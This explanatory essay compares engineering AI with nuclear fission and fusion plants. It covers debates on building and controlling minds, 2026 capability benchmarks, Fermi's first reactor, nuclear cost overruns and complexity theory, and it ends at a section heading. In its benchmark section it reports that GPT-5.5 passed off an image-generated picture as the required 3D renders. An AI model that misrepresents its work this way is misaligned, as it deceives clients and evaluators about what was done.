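# Is a mind harder to build than a nuclear plant? Comparisons between AI and other engineering, and where they mislead

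## What is being compared, and what do people conclude from it?

People who want to know how hard it is to build artificial intelligence (AI), or to control it, often compare it with a technology that engineers already understand. Common choices are the aeroplane and nuclear power, including both today's fission reactors and the fusion plants that physicists have been trying to make practical for decades. These comparisons appear in philosophy, in forecasts of when AI will match human ability, and in arguments about the dangers of very powerful AI. People draw contradictory conclusions from them.

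In its plainest form the comparison runs as follows. A fission reactor works by a chain reaction: an atomic nucleus splits and releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split further nuclei. Physicists have measured how readily this happens in different materials, so engineers can calculate how a given design will behave before anyone builds it. Nobody can calculate a mind in that way. No equation exists into which a researcher could put the cells of a brain, or the design of an AI system, and read off everything it will be able to do. ("Mind" is shorthand here for whatever produces the abilities to learn, reason and act across many domains. The word implies nothing about consciousness.)

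Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw the most sweeping conclusion from this contrast, that engineers will never build a mind. They argue that engineers can build a machine to meet set requirements only when a mathematical model predicts its behaviour well enough. A reactor in normal operation has such a model, but they argue that human intelligence cannot have one.

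*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a similar contrast to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as able as humans across most intellectual tasks. It argues that nobody should expect AGI to come sooner than fusion, because fusion has known physical laws, a blueprint that scientists trust and funding in the tens of billions of dollars, while AGI has none of these.

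In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that the gap in understanding matters far less. He calls the complexity and mysteriousness of the human brain "almost zero evidence" that AI able to transform the world will be difficult to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated things even where a simple design would do. He compares AI with aeroplanes, which inventors got into the air while much about how birds fly was still unknown.

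Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence, an AI system far more able than humans across most intellectual tasks, could wipe out humanity. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the subject, they write that nuclear weapons and power plants seem "dramatically simpler to manage" than smarter-than-human AI.

### Building a mind and controlling one

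These four positions mix three different claims: that nobody can build a mind, that building one will take a long time, and that a mind will be hard to control once somebody has built it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. A long delay would not prove this, since merely difficult technologies, such as fusion power, can also take decades. One working example would refute it, but only if both sides agreed on what counts as an example, which is hard to achieve. When ChatGPT appeared, some commentators greeted it as an early AGI, while Landgrebe and Smith classed it as narrow AI, arguing that it could respond only to matters its training material covered.

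The fusion post is about how long AGI will take, and its argument assumes that AGI is possible. Kokotajlo's essay is also about timing, but he only tries to refute one family of arguments for a long wait, those that list features of the brain nobody can yet reproduce. He does not think this shows that the wait will be short, and he calls the precedent of flight weak evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with control. The strength of their comparison between a superintelligence and a power plant does not depend on whether the superintelligence takes three years to build or thirty. Someone can therefore agree with Kokotajlo about building and with Yudkowsky and Soares about control. The two views even reinforce each other, because if a mind is easy to build, people have less time to learn how to control it. By contrast, a reader persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith need not worry about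 controlling a superintelligence.

Researchers use *alignment* to mean making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers intend. In this debate, "control" mostly means alignment, but it also includes being able to watch, restrict or switch off a system whose goals have turned out wrong.

Making a technology work and controlling it can be separate problems, as nuclear fusion shows. One commenter under *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* pointed out that fusion itself is easy and has been around for about 70 years in the hydrogen bomb, while controlled fusion is hard. A reactor that nobody can hold steady is a failed power plant, so control is part of building one. An AI system, by contrast, might be extremely good at writing software or planning a campaign and still pursue something its developers never asked for. The same commenter suspected that AGI, once achieved,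 would sustain itself as a bomb does, and would therefore be easier to make than a fusion reactor. That may be right, but a system that keeps running without a delicate balance is also harder to control.

### Neural networks, weights and training

Whether anyone can calculate what an AI system will do depends on how developers build it. The leading systems today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of the hand-written rules of an ordinary program.

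The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on after one small fixed step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, the output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit passes on zero. If the second weight is −0.25 instead, the total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the unit passes on 1. A single unit does only simple arithmetic like this, but a large language model, the sort of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights that together turn the text of a question into the text of an answer.

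During training, a program rather than a person sets those weights, adjusting them to improve a score on data or tasks. A language model starts with more or less random weights. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then compares those probabilities with the word that came next, works out for every weight whether a slight increase or decrease would have given a better result, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training use a different score, for example whether software passes its tests or whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

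Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and the score, and training produces the weights. Every step inside a neural network is multiplication, addition or another simple operation, and developers can inspect the exact value of every weight. In that sense they know more about their machine than a reactor engineer knows about the inside of a fuel rod. But they have no theory that would let them use the weights to predict how the system will act in a situation nobody has tried. Yudkowsky and Soares see a potential advantage over reactor engineers, who can't choose the physics that governs a reactor. They argue that people who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI system thinks, but that nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding.

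### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Some of these arguments date from when AI systems could do much less, so it helps to know the current state of AI before weighing them. When Kokotajlo wrote his essay, the largest neural network was, by his estimate, one-thousandth the size of the human brain. The fusion post put the cost of the largest AGI projects in the tens of millions of dollars and described a consensus that existing designs would not work at any scale.

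The Remote Labor Index is one measure that tracks whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional 11.5 hours or more. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best figure of 15.8% by the summer of 2026, and on 9 November the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better tools, rather than better networks, may account for some of that rise,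 because for the summer tests the evaluators also gave the models more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. Even so, a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is very fast, and the designers built the test to resemble paid work.

Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But length is a poor guide to difficulty on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed when the work took humans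 longer.

AI models do less well on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none reached the standard the group expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why models can do so well on ordinary benchmarks and still fall short at a job: many benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often calibrate them against earlier AI systems instead of against people, and developers sometimes train models to the test.

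Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI. His definition covers only intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and the standard is the performance of most human experts. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told the model to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and drew up a plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether it could run the business. He also asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model could fix such faults within minutes of his pointing them out, but it did not detect them without his help.

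Of the three claims, these results most weaken the view that AGI must be a long way off, at least where that view rests on the weakness of existing designs. They count for less against Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that good output is a sign of intelligence. They provide little evidence about control, because a client's willingness to accept a floor plan doesn't measure whether developers can make a system more able than themselves do what they intend. One project in the index does touch on conduct. The brief called for photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a handsome picture that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety notes that an evaluator has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry to catch the substitution.

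## What makes a nuclear plant hard to build?

A reactor differs from a mind in that engineers can calculate how its chain reaction will behave. Those calculations help much less with the surrounding concrete, pipework and inspections, where modern nuclear projects tend to go wrong.

Building a nuclear plant involves three tasks of very different difficulty: finding the principle, making it work once, and running it safely and cheaply for decades. Physicists got through the first two quickly. In the autumn of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear evidence of fission. Four years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a working reactor. Engineers have been working on the third task ever since. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government reactor research centre, once an idea has been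 proved, engineers usually build a prototype, often smaller than full size, to test fuel and components, then a demonstration plant large enough to show what the electricity will cost, and only then a full-scale plant.

### The chain reaction and its narrow margin

Each fission of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, releases two or three neutrons. Some leak out of the reactor, some are absorbed by other materials, and some cause new fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.99, a thousand fissions lead to 990, then to 980, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is "critical" and its power holds steady. If k is above 1, the power grows exponentially. In an account that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Fermi compared the process to a fire in a rubbish heap, where each burning scrap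 lights others until the whole heap is in flames.

The speed of the growth depends on ℓ, the average lifetime of a neutron between its release and the fission it causes. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) gives the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) as

τ = ℓ / (k − 1).

If ℓ is a ten-thousandth of a second and k is 1.001, then τ is a tenth of a second, and the power multiplies by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in one second. The paper's example comes to about 20,000. No motor could push a control rod, a bar of neutron-absorbing material, into the reactor quickly enough to stop the increase.

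Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. Nearly all are "prompt" neutrons, which appear almost at the instant of fission, but some fragments of the split nucleus release a neutron seconds later. *Nuclear fission* (2026), a review of the field, puts these delayed neutrons at only about 0.65% of the total for uranium-235. If their average delay is ten seconds, they add 0.0065 × 10 = 0.065 seconds to the average neutron lifetime, making it about 650 times longer. With k still at 1.001, τ rises from a tenth of a second to about 65 seconds, and the power now grows by about 1.5% in a second, which is slow enough for an operator to control by hand.

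This works only as long as the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. Prompt neutrons make up 99.35% of the total, so their multiplication factor on their own is 0.9935 × k. At k = 1.001 that is about 0.9945, too low to keep the reaction going without the delayed neutrons. Once k passes about 1.0065 (1/0.9935), the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, so the delayed neutrons no longer slow its growth and the power doubles in a small fraction of a second. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) notes that a nuclear weapon has to operate in this region. A power reactor that entered it would wreck itself, though without the force of a bomb.

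A reactor that runs on uranium-235 has a usable margin of about 0.65%, from a k of 1 to about 1.0065. This margin is narrow, but physicists know where it lies and can measure how close a reactor is to either edge.

### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium that Fermi's team stacked by hand in a squash court under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. Layers of solid graphite alternated with layers of graphite that held lumps of uranium. The graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), the declassified report on the work, lists 385.5 tons of graphite and 46.5 tons of uranium lumps, most of them uranium oxide because only about six tons of the pure metal existed. The workshop cut 40,000 graphite bricks and drilled 22,000 holes.

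The main difficulty was getting pure enough materials, because impurities absorb neutrons. For a long time nobody knew whether k could exceed 1 with natural uranium. The team built stacks too small to sustain a reaction, put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. From this they calculated k for an infinitely large stack of the same materials. It was 1.039 for uranium oxide in the best brand of graphite and 1.032 in a less pure brand. A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface, so the size it needed, and whether it would work at all, depended on these few percent.

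*The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946), a narrative history based largely on participants' recollections, counts thirty of these trial piles. Work on the thirty-first, the real one, began on 16 November 1942, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. Two crews working almost around the clock finished it on 1 December.

Fermi predicted the critical point by taking measurements as the pile grew. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that reading. As a pile approaches criticality, the neutron count at its centre rises towards infinity, so this ratio falls towards zero. It was 390 at 15 layers, 70 at 45 layers and 9.5 at 54 layers. A line through the points reached zero at about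 the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. Allardice and Trapnell say that Fermi could predict the critical point almost to the brick, days in advance.

Fermi's earlier predictions had been much worse. The original plan was for a sphere of about 75 layers, inside a bag of balloon cloth so that the team could pump out the air if the pile fell short of criticality. The pile needed fewer layers and no bag. Fermi's report concludes that the estimates of k from the trial piles were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half of the 0.65% margin. An error of that size could have been dangerous to anyone who simply built to the plan. It did no harm here because the team checked the pile against the theory at every stage and, well before the critical layer, had inserted strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber. Any one strip could keep the reaction from sustaining itself.

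On 2 December the physicist George Weil drew the last control rod out in steps. After each one Fermi did some arithmetic on a slide rule and pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off, and it did. Before the final step, in mid-afternoon, he said that this time the line would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, where they credit Fermi's understanding, more than any safety procedure, with preventing a disaster. They say that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes. In 28 minutes that makes 14 doublings, a factor of

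2¹⁴ = 16,384.

Fermi's report suggests that the pile's intensity could grow faster than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. The formula for τ agrees fairly well, giving 0.065/0.0006, or about 108 seconds, for a factor of e and 75 seconds for a doubling. At one doubling a minute, the intensity would grow by a factor of about 270 million in 28 minutes, so the figure of 16,384 depends heavily on the pace they assume. Fermi had predicted the shape of the curve, and the chart matched his prediction.

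Operating the pile turned out to be easy. Fermi describes pulling the rod out, waiting a few minutes for the power to reach the desired level, and pushing the rod back to about the critical position. After that, the operator only had to move it a centimetre or two every so often to compensate for changes in air pressure. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it.

### From a pile of bricks to a working plant

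The scientists often joked that the public would think them crazy if it saw how they were spending $1.5 million of its money. Hanford, the complex in Washington State that used the same principle to make plutonium for bombs, cost $350 million.

Much of the difference came from power. Chicago Pile-1 reached about half a watt in its first run. Ten days later the team took it up to 200 watts, and went no higher because they had to limit the radiation outside the building. The pile had no cooling system. A large power plant produces around three billion watts of heat, and a coolant has to carry all of it away continuously. Even after operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat.

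The choice of coolant affects the rest of the design. Touran, a nuclear engineer, gives an example from Hanford in published notes on the memoirs of the reactor physicist Alvin Weinberg. Helium seemed the natural choice because it hardly interferes with neutrons, but Eugene Wigner, who led the design, worried about containing the hot gas, building large enough compressors, and removing the plutonium without losing the helium. He proposed ordinary water instead, and his group completed a design for a 500-megawatt reactor in four months.

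DuPont, the chemical company in charge of construction, wanted to go slowly and check things, which Wigner resented. It added more fuel tubes than the physicists' design called for. After start-up, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, built up in the reactor and stifled the reaction. Only the extra fuel made up for the loss, and Wigner later apologised. The theory of the chain reaction was sound, but the physicists had left out an effect that matters only at high power, and they could not have observed it in a pile running at 200 watts.

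Materials also change under radiation. When Walter Zinn's staff at Argonne tested a promising organic coolant, its hydrogen formed gas bubbles that absorbed neutrons, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). The metal cladding around the fuel has to withstand years of heat, water and radiation while keeping radioactive fission products inside.

In June 1953, Hyman Rickover, the US Navy captain in charge of developing nuclear submarines, wrote a memo distinguishing "academic" reactors from "practical" ones (*Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*). An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, but it is not being built. A practical reactor is under construction, behind schedule, very expensive and complicated, and it requires an immense amount of work on apparently trivial matters such as corrosion. Rickover wrote that people with academic reactors talk about them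 with great confidence, while those with practical ones, "humbled by their experiences, speak less and worry more."

His example was a typical paper design, in which uranium rods in simple cladding sat in water at 600 °F and yielded at least 10,000 megawatt-days of energy per ton. In practice, no fuel of that type had yielded more than 4,000. Eight years of work at Hanford and related laboratories had failed to produce cladding that performed really well even at 200 °F, and uranium reacts violently with water at 600 °F.

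Rickover was hardly neutral, since he was defending the kind of work he did himself, but he knew what it involved. Time magazine reported that his own plant, in the Idaho desert, had started turning a shaft on 31 May, five days before the date on the memo. He had skipped the usual sequence and ordered a full-scale prototype at the outset. The goal in his example also turned out to be attainable. Touran points out in a note to the memo that reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of low-enriched uranium, in hot water under high pressure. But the goal on paper gave no idea of how much work it would take to build a reactor that could meet it.

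A commercial plant also has to satisfy a regulator. Its containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, must hold in radioactive material during an accident and withstand the impact of an aircraft. In the United States, the rules of the 1970s came to cover details such as placing concrete and testing reinforcing bars, which builders had handled more informally in the 1960s. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator demanded more documentation, and companies set up quality assurance programmes to prove that each part matched the design. A mistake that an ordinary builder would simply patch can require new drawings, a new analysis and another inspection.

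### Why plants cost more than planned

The Vogtle project in Georgia, which added two reactors to an existing plant, shows how far costs can overrun. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) gave its estimated cost as $25 billion, up from an initial $14 billion, and expected it to rise further. By the time the second reactor entered service in April 2024, the usual estimate was about $35 billion. The owners of a similar project, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

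Engineers generally expect a technology to get cheaper with practice. They express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. One widely used set of guidelines assumes 6% for advanced reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest, and found a learning rate of minus 115%, meaning that the cost of a plant rose to 2.15 times its previous level with each doubling of total capacity. To check whether some designs had become cheaper despite this average, they looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built in large numbers. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

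A study that split the cost of one common plant design into 61 accounts found that indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The reactor hardware was nominally the same throughout. Worker surveys from the period found that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. Tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded, and crews from different trades got in each other's way. Decades later, workers at Vogtle and V.C. Summer installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

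People often blame safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues looked most closely at the containment building, and attributed about a third of the rise in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to prescriptive safety requirements. However, the containment building accounts for only a few percent of a plant's cost, and the researchers had to judge what caused each change. Rules can also add to costs indirectly, for example when they change halfway through construction and crews have to redo finished work.

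*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two official cost models for an American plant of the same type and size entering service in 1987, one for a well-run project and one for a project with typical experience. The typical project cost $2.53 billion before interest, 74% more than the well-run one, and took 98 months instead of 72. The paper's own model attributes 47.7% of the total overrun to rework, 30.1% to low productivity on the site, 18.2% to extra interest and 4.0% to late supplies. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, including a productivity figure taken from Vogtle. The physics was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the differences in cost and time.

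Grubler (2010) found that the cost of building reactors rose substantially in France, even though its central decision-making, standard designs and stable regulation seemed to be the right conditions for keeping costs down. His paper, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, reconstructs the programme's costs from little-known public records. According to a summary of his result in slides from CERNA, a French economics research centre, reactors installed after 1990 cost 3.5 times as much to build per unit of capacity as those of 1974. Grubler called this "negative learning". His earlier working paper, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, suggests that the real cost of expanding a technology this large and complex may be impossible to know in advance. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a reactor in normal operation has a good mathematical model, but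 nobody has a comparably good model of a nuclear construction site.

Other economists dispute how bad the French record is. Escobar Rangel and Leveque reworked it with figures from the Cour des Comptes, the national audit office, and found a smaller escalation than Grubler had. In their analysis, moving to larger reactors raised costs, while repeating the same model lowered them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes that negative learning is inherent to nuclear power at all, noting that people rarely get worse at something by doing more of it. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but its objection is reasonable, because average costs can rise when each new plant is bigger and more complicated, even if practice helps.

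That explanation fits France better than the United States, where costs rose within each standard design. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution, however, that plants of the same nominal design were never quite identical. Construction speed and cost also depend on the country. Since 1990, China, Japan and South Korea have built plants faster than the global median, and one study found that Japanese construction costs stayed stable between 1980 and 2011. Independently verified cost figures from all three countries are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much cheaper their plants are.

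## In what sense can one thing be harder to engineer than another?

Chicago Pile-1 and the new reactors at Vogtle depend on the same chain reaction, but Fermi's team stacked the pile in about two weeks, while the two reactors at Vogtle cost about $35 billion. Anyone would call Vogtle harder. Before comparing either of them with a mind, it helps to split "harder" into seven questions:

- How many parts does the thing have?
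- When an engineer changes one part, how many others have to change too?
- How long are the shortest instructions that would let somebody make it?
- Does anyone know the principles that govern its behaviour?
- Can its builders state in advance what counts as success, and test for it?
- How much time and money does one trial take?
- How large an error can it tolerate?

A project can be easy on some of these measures and very hard on others.

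### Parts and their connections

Counting parts is the crudest way to measure how hard something is to engineer. Fermi's reactor, Chicago Pile-1, had more than 60,000 pieces. His workshop cut 40,000 graphite bricks, and Argonne National Laboratory counts 22,000 uranium slugs. But the pieces were of only a few kinds, and they fitted together so regularly that a crew could stack them by hand.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon calls a system complex when it has many parts that interact "in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knows all the parts and the laws by which they interact can't easily work out what the whole will do.

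Simon illustrates the value of good structure with two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so an interruption undoes only a few parts' work. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, because Tempus can expect to add 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170.

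Hora's watches have as many parts as Tempus's, but he can finish one group of parts without worrying about the rest. Simon calls a looser version of this property *near-decomposability*. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, but differences between rooms take days to disappear. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a few hours. Over several days the rooms affect each other, but one thermometer in each is enough to track the changes.

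Engineers can study a nearly decomposable machine piece by piece, as Fermi's team did. Their pile contained three different lattices, or arrangements of uranium in graphite, and according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the team had measured each in a separate trial pile before building the real one. Simon thought most complex things in nature were nearly decomposable too, partly because evolution, like Hora, needs stable intermediate stages. But he also pointed out that nerve cells allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, so distant parts of a brain may still depend closely on each other.

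### How connections slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2011) uses the idea of interdependent parts to predict costs. According to MIT News, technologies ranging from transistors to coal-fired power plants inspired the work.

Their model treats a technology as n components, each with its own cost. A change to one component affects d components in total: itself and d − 1 others. At every step the simulation picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all the components it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. After t attempts, the cost of the whole technology is approximately

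c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd)).

Here c(0) is the starting cost, t₀ sets the length of a slow early phase, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component.

d matters so much because several random draws have to turn out well together. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. If d is 1, one attempt in ten brings an improvement. If d is 3, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6 = 0.0045, or about one in 220.

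In the long run, halving the cost requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^(γd). If γ is 1, the total has to double when d is 1, rise eightfold when d is 3, and rise about a thousandfold when d is 10. The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent, so extra components prolong the slow early phase but don't change the eventual rate of improvement.

In real designs, some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve then comes to make up most of the total cost, which stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops suddenly.

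Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, were the first to test the prediction empirically. Few technologies have published maps of which component affects which, so they counted six keywords in patents, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that inventors often use when dealing with an unwanted effect of one part on another. Across 27 technologies, those with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the keyword measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. The measure is rough, since magnetic resonance imaging had one of the lowest counts even though the paper lists an MRI machine among complex products.

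The engineer Daniel Whitney argues that physics limits how far designers can separate the parts of a machine. Computer chips process information at very low power, which lets designers isolate components from one another. Machines that handle a lot of power, such as nuclear plants, need closely matched components to work efficiently, and they produce heat and other side effects on a scale similar to the power they handle.

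The model assumes blind trial and error, but McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. Training a neural network isn't blind either, since the program calculates which way to adjust each weight. The model also rejects any change that raises the cost, so it can explain why nuclear plants might get cheaper slowly, but not why American ones became more expensive.

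### Instructions, principles and tests

The length of the instructions for making something depends on what kind of instructions they are. Simon distinguishes a blueprint, which describes the finished object, from a recipe, which describes how to produce it. The blueprint for a circle is the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, and the recipe is to swing a compass round. Instructions can also be shorter when an object has repeating patterns, which let Simon describe a square of 64 letters in 35 symbols. If an object has no such patterns, the shortest description is a full list of its parts.

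A blueprint for a human brain would have to list every connection between its cells. The genome is much shorter and more like a recipe, although it works only inside a living cell and leaves a great deal to be shaped by experience. Developers of a language model likewise write a fairly short training program, and training then sets billions of weights. No comparable recipe is known for a nuclear plant, and its builders need drawings and specifications for a huge variety of parts.

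Knowing the governing principles is different from having short instructions. Knowing the principles can mean knowing the laws that each part obeys, or being able to predict the whole from those laws. Simon's definition of complexity depends on the gap between these two kinds of knowledge, which is wide for a neural network and was very narrow for Chicago Pile-1.

Builders who lack a theory can still make progress if they can tell a better attempt from a worse one. Simon argues that successful search, whether by evolution or by a person solving a problem, always relies on feedback from the environment. The simulation by McNerney and colleagues also has to compare the new cost with the old before it keeps or rejects a change. For the pile, the test was whether the pen on a chart kept climbing. It is easy to score a language model's next-word predictions or check whether its software works,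 but harder to score its judgement.

### What a trial costs

McNerney and colleagues count attempts, not years or dollars, so the pace of progress also depends on how quickly and cheaply developers can make each attempt. In the long run, with γ equal to 1, a hundredfold fall in cost takes 100 times as many attempts for a technology with d = 1 and a million times as many for one with d = 3. Developers of the second technology can match the pace of the first only if they make attempts 10,000 times as quickly.

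Fermi's team built thirty trial piles before the real one, and even that was cheap by later standards, at $2.7 million by Argonne's estimate. A company that wants to learn from a full-size commercial plant has to wait most of a decade and spend billions.

Smaller experiments don't entirely solve this problem. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, compares 12 low-carbon technologies and explains their different rates of cost reduction by how complex their designs are and how much they need to be customised for each site. According to a summary from IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, highly complex technologies take a long time to refine because they are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory. The xenon that shut down the Hanford reactor is a good example.

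Modular designs make trial and error easier because builders can learn from every copy. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) contrasts Monju, a Japanese prototype reactor, with Tesla's Gigafactory and a school-building programme in Nepal. It describes everything at Monju as made to order for that plant, and the work slowed as it went on. At the factory and the schools, crews repeated the same modules and got faster.

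*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) found that, across many energy technologies, small units tend to have higher learning rates than large ones. Unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in these rates, and nuclear power is an outlier with a strongly negative rate. Data on 350 electricity projects also show that cost overruns tend to increase with size for nuclear plants but decrease for solar and wind farms, which grow by adding copies of a standard unit.

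Fusion may run into the same difficulty. Lingxi Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at the size, complexity and need for customisation of fusion plants and concluded that costs would probably fall by 2–8% with each doubling of the number built, much less than current projections assume. At a learning rate of 20%, the sixteenth plant would cost 41% as much as the first, but at a rate of 2% it would cost 92% as much.

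A large language model is expensive to train, but its developers can try out an idea on a much smaller network first. They can run many such trials at once, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. How much they learn about the large model depends on the question. A trial may show that a new layout predicts text better without showing how a much more capable system would behave.

### Tolerance for error

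A machine that tolerates large errors lets its builders learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow uses two properties to explain why some technologies tolerate less error. He does so in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

*Interactive complexity* means separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has more of it than an assembly line, where a fault in the middle won't unexpectedly interact with one at the end. *Tight coupling* means the process can't be paused, the steps must follow a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

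Some systems are tightly coupled or interactively complex, but not both. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent, somebody else can take the class. Perrow places nuclear plants near the top of both scales.

His main example is Three Mile Island, where four failures coincided in 1979. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

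Perrow concludes that accidents of this sort are inevitable in such plants, though rare. He attributes the Chernobyl explosion instead to large, avoidable mistakes. Supporters of a rival approach, *high reliability theory*, put more faith in training and in learning from experience. Perrow accepts that designers may eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable, since most technologies that began with both properties have lost at least one.

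Perrow is concerned with connections between failures while a plant is running, whereas the model by McNerney and colleagues deals with design changes that force other changes. An engineer can reduce one kind of connection without reducing the other. For example, adding a backup pump may require no other design changes but still create a new way for failures to combine.

### Four things on seven measures

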